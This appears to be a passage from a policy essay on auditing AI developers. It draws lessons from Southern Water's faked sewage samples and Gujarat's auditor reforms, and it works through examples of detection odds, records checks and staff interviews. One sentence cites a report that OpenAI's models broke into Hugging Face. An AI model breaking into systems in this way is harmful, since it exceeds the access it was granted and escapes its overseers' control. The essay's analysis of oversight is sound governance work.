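Under the sampling rules, if no treated water was flowing when the sampler came, the missing sample counted as a pass and nobody had to return. The flow can stop for innocent reasons, especially at small treatment works outside busy hours. But according to Ofwat's penalty decision (2019), Southern Water staff worked out when samples were due and stopped the flow on purpose, either sending wastewater to other works by tanker or recirculating it within the same works. Emails showed that this went on between 2010 and 2017 and that senior managers were involved.

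For 2015–16, the company reported that only two of its 293 treatment works with numerical limits had failed, and called this its best performance ever. The corrected figure was six. Small differences like this mattered because the penalties were steep, and the company avoided about £75 million in penalties over several years.

The discovery took years and began outside Ofwat. In December 2016 the Environment Agency told Ofwat that it was investigating Southern Water's data. Ofwat demanded documents in June 2017, and Southern Water found the evidence that November while retrieving old emails to comply. The company's investigators eventually searched about three million emails and attachments.

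To correct its figures, Southern Water compared 584 missing samples with flow sensor data, tanker records and other samples from around the same dates. It concluded that staff had probably caused 170 of the missing samples. Outside consultants reviewed the method. The tanker records were useful because the company kept them to manage its tankers, so anyone who faked a missing sample would have had to think of falsifying those records too.

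The false figures also hid neglected equipment. Ofwat found that important equipment had failed because Southern Water invested too late or maintained it badly. In a wider review, the company found 991 problems at 245 works, from illegible signs to storm tanks that were too small. By April 2019 it estimated the capital cost of fixing them at about £26 million.

### When a firm reports the figures that decide its penalty

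Ofwat valued the 2019 settlement at £126 million: £123 million for customers and a £3 million fine. About £91 million of the customers' share only made up for the penalties the company had avoided and the delay in paying them. Ofwat valued the punishment itself at £37.7 million and let the company pay most of it through lower bills.

The earlier condition for fines shows how weak this punishment was. With a saving S of £91.2 million, which the company has to repay if caught, and a further punishment F of £37.7 million, misreporting stops paying when

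p ≥ S/(S + F) = 91.2/128.9

or about 71%. Unless the chance of discovery was at least that high, a company that cared only about money would have gained on average. The calculation leaves out damage to the company's reputation and any criminal fines, which depended on separate investigations by the Environment Agency.

A penalty for bad results gives a firm more reason to fix the problem, but also more reason to fake good results. Suppose a repair costs $10 million, the penalty for a bad result is $15 million, and faking a good result costs $1 million. A firm caught faking pays the $15 million penalty plus a fine of the same size. If the chance of being caught is 20%, faking costs an average of 1 + 0.2 × 30 = $7 million, so the firm fakes the result. At 40%, faking costs an average of $13 million, so the firm makes the repair. Without any penalty, the firm would skip the repair but have no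 reason to lie.

AI developers will also have missing results, for example when an evaluation crashes, a monitor goes offline, or an outside tester doesn't get access in time. If a regulator counted these gaps as passes, it would repeat the mistake in the sewage rules. A second sampling programme at the same treatment works avoided the problem by setting a new date whenever there was no flow. An AI regulator could require the developer to repeat the test, and count it as a failure if the result is still missing after a month. The people who schedule surprise tests should also be separate from the teams they test, unlike at Southern Water.

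### Auditing a whole AI company

Testing a finished model would not reveal an unfilled security job or a cancelled research project. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including its information security, the models it uses internally and how it makes decisions about safety. Auditors would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Several co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and might gain from more auditing, but they openly acknowledge what auditors cannot yet do.

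One proposed framework defines four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 reflects the best current practice and would be the baseline for all frontier AI. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly judge a particular system. Level 2 is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Auditors would see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company.

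Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at Level 4. For now, even a good audit could miss a cut to safety work that a developer was determined to hide. It would be more likely to catch careless cuts, or cuts that managers had not tried to disguise.

An audit can also go out of date. If auditors find ten people testing models in January and five of them leave in March, the January report is no longer accurate. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors list the conditions each finding depends on, and that the finding expire when those conditions change. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as governance at intervals, and return after a major release or a serious incident.

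To protect auditors' independence, the proposal calls for standard terms that stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. A new body would accredit auditors and could expel bad ones, much as an oversight board has done for American financial auditors since 2002.

It is less clear who should pay auditors. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company, but they don't commit to one in their eight recommended next steps. A pool funded by a levy, as suggested above, would stop a developer from withholding an auditor's fee. Government funding would do the same, but it would depend on yearly budgets, and officials might want to avoid bad news about a company they rely on. Insurers could pay where they would have to cover the losses, though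 a frontier developer may not need their insurance. The levy seems the best of these options if developers don't control the pool.

### The auditors hired under the White House Accord

The six signatories are due to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The table compares what is known about this arrangement with Gujarat's two systems and the proposal for AI audits.

| Question | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, experiment | Proposed AI audits | White House Accord |
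|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The factory | A lottery | Not settled, but standard terms limit shopping around | The developer |
| Who pays? | The factory | A central pool | Not settled | Apparently the developer |
| What may the auditor see? | The factory and its emissions | The same | Confidential records across the company, and staff | No terms appear to be public |
| Who checks the auditor? | The regulator, rarely | Colleges that repeat 20% of readings | An accrediting body | Nobody named so far |
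| Who reads the report? | The factory and the regulator | The same | Directors, executives and sometimes regulators; a summary for others | A board committee oversees the findings |

The accord resembles the old system in Gujarat in how auditors are chosen and paid. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could therefore hire the firm that designed its safety controls to assess them, or leave its weakest area out of the assessment. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter requirements for auditors, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

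The auditors' reports may also have little force, because the accord is voluntary. In Gujarat, the dirtiest factories cleaned up under a regulator that had cut off utilities to about a tenth of the factories in the year before the experiment. Directors who read a critical AI audit could order changes, but the accord appears to set no penalty if they don't.

It is still unclear whether the auditors will be able to choose which employees to interview, see how a developer divides its computing power or take serious concerns to the government, and much could depend on their contracts. A developer could answer most of these questions by publishing its auditor's terms of engagement, which would reveal few secrets.

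### Records kept for other purposes

AI developers, like Southern Water, keep records for reasons unrelated to regulation. Payroll shows whom they employ, cloud bills show how much computing power they rent, and login records show who used which systems. In the invented example below, an auditor compares two reported figures with four such records.

| Developer's claim | Record | What the record shows |
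|---|---|---|
| 60 safety researchers | Payroll | 60 people with that job title |
| 60 safety researchers | Logins to safety research systems | 38 people logged in during the quarter |
| 5% of rented computing power goes to safety | Cloud bill | The total matches the developer's accounts |
| 5% of rented computing power goes to safety | Log of computing jobs | Safety teams started jobs that used 3% |

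An auditor who saw only the payroll and the cloud bill would find nothing wrong. The other two records suggest that some researchers have moved to other work and that the developer has overstated how much computing it used for safety. The auditor would need to ask before concluding either, because some researchers may have spent the quarter writing and a product team may have run safety tests.

Cloud bills are less useful for Google, which runs its own data centres, and some cloud companies have invested in the developers they supply. The developer also controls its own job log. It could send the auditor a digital fingerprint of each day's log, a short code calculated from the contents. If anyone edited the log afterwards, the code would no longer match. This would not stop someone from mislabelling a job when first logging it.

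Checks are most useful when they rely on different records. If three independent checks each have a 30% chance of finding a cut, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. By the earlier formula, the fine needed to deter a $50 million cut would fall from $167 million to about $76 million. If all three relied on the same false spreadsheet, the chance would stay at 30%. Accurate records may also not show why spending fell, as Overland's auditors found at PG&E.

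### Asking staff instead of waiting for them

Employees often know about a problem long before outsiders do. Southern Water's staff openly discussed the faked samples in emails, yet Ofwat first heard of the problem from another regulator. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before its models broke into Hugging Face. Legal protection for whistleblowers, such as California's, helps only if an employee chooses to report a problem and someone who can act on the report takes it seriously.

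An auditor can learn about hidden cuts more easily by interviewing staff than by waiting for someone to report them. Suppose five members of a 20-person safety team know that managers cancelled a set of tests. If each has a 3% chance of reporting it unprompted, the chance of at least one report is about 14%. If the auditor instead interviews eight of the 20, chosen at random, the chance of interviewing at least one of the five is 95%. Even if each of the five would disclose the cancellation only half the time when asked, the auditor has about a 69% chance of hearing about it.

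Routine interviews also protect the people who talk, because managers cannot tell who raised the matter. The auditor should choose whom to interview and ask about specific events, such as whether anyone shortened a test or told staff not to record a finding. Former employees are worth interviewing too, if the developer releases them from any agreement not to talk. Some accounts will be mistaken or come from people with a grievance, so the auditor should check every account against the records before reporting a cut as fact.

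Surprise visits work best for checking things that managers could fix just for the day of an announced visit, such as whether a door is guarded or a monitor is switched on. But a few visits can easily miss a problem. If a developer turned a monitor off for 60 days a year, four visits on random days would have about a 51% chance of catching it. An unannounced request for the monitor's logs from 50 random dates would almost certainly reveal the gap, if the logs were genuine.

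### Leaks and paperwork

Each auditor with access to model weights or security plans is another person a thief could bribe or hack. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. AI systems could also reduce the risk of leaks by summarising documents that are too sensitive to share. The auditor would have to trust the summary, so the developer should not be the only one to choose or instruct the system. Most checks on staffing and computing power don't require access to the weights.

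Audits also take time from the people who do safety work. If 100 safety staff each spent two of their 20 working days a month on an audit, the developer would lose the equivalent of ten full-time people. In one extreme case, PG&E's inspection team spent much of six months preparing for a single safety audit. An auditor can limit the burden by using existing logs and payroll data instead of asking for new reports, and by sending most follow-up questions to managers.

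In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of about $7,300, mainly from cleaner water. No comparable estimate appears to exist for AI audits. Such audits would cost far more per company, and nobody can yet put a value on the harm they would prevent. Desai warns that smaller developers might not afford a demanding audit. A levy based on company size would help them, and regulators could reserve the most thorough audits for the developers with the most capable models.
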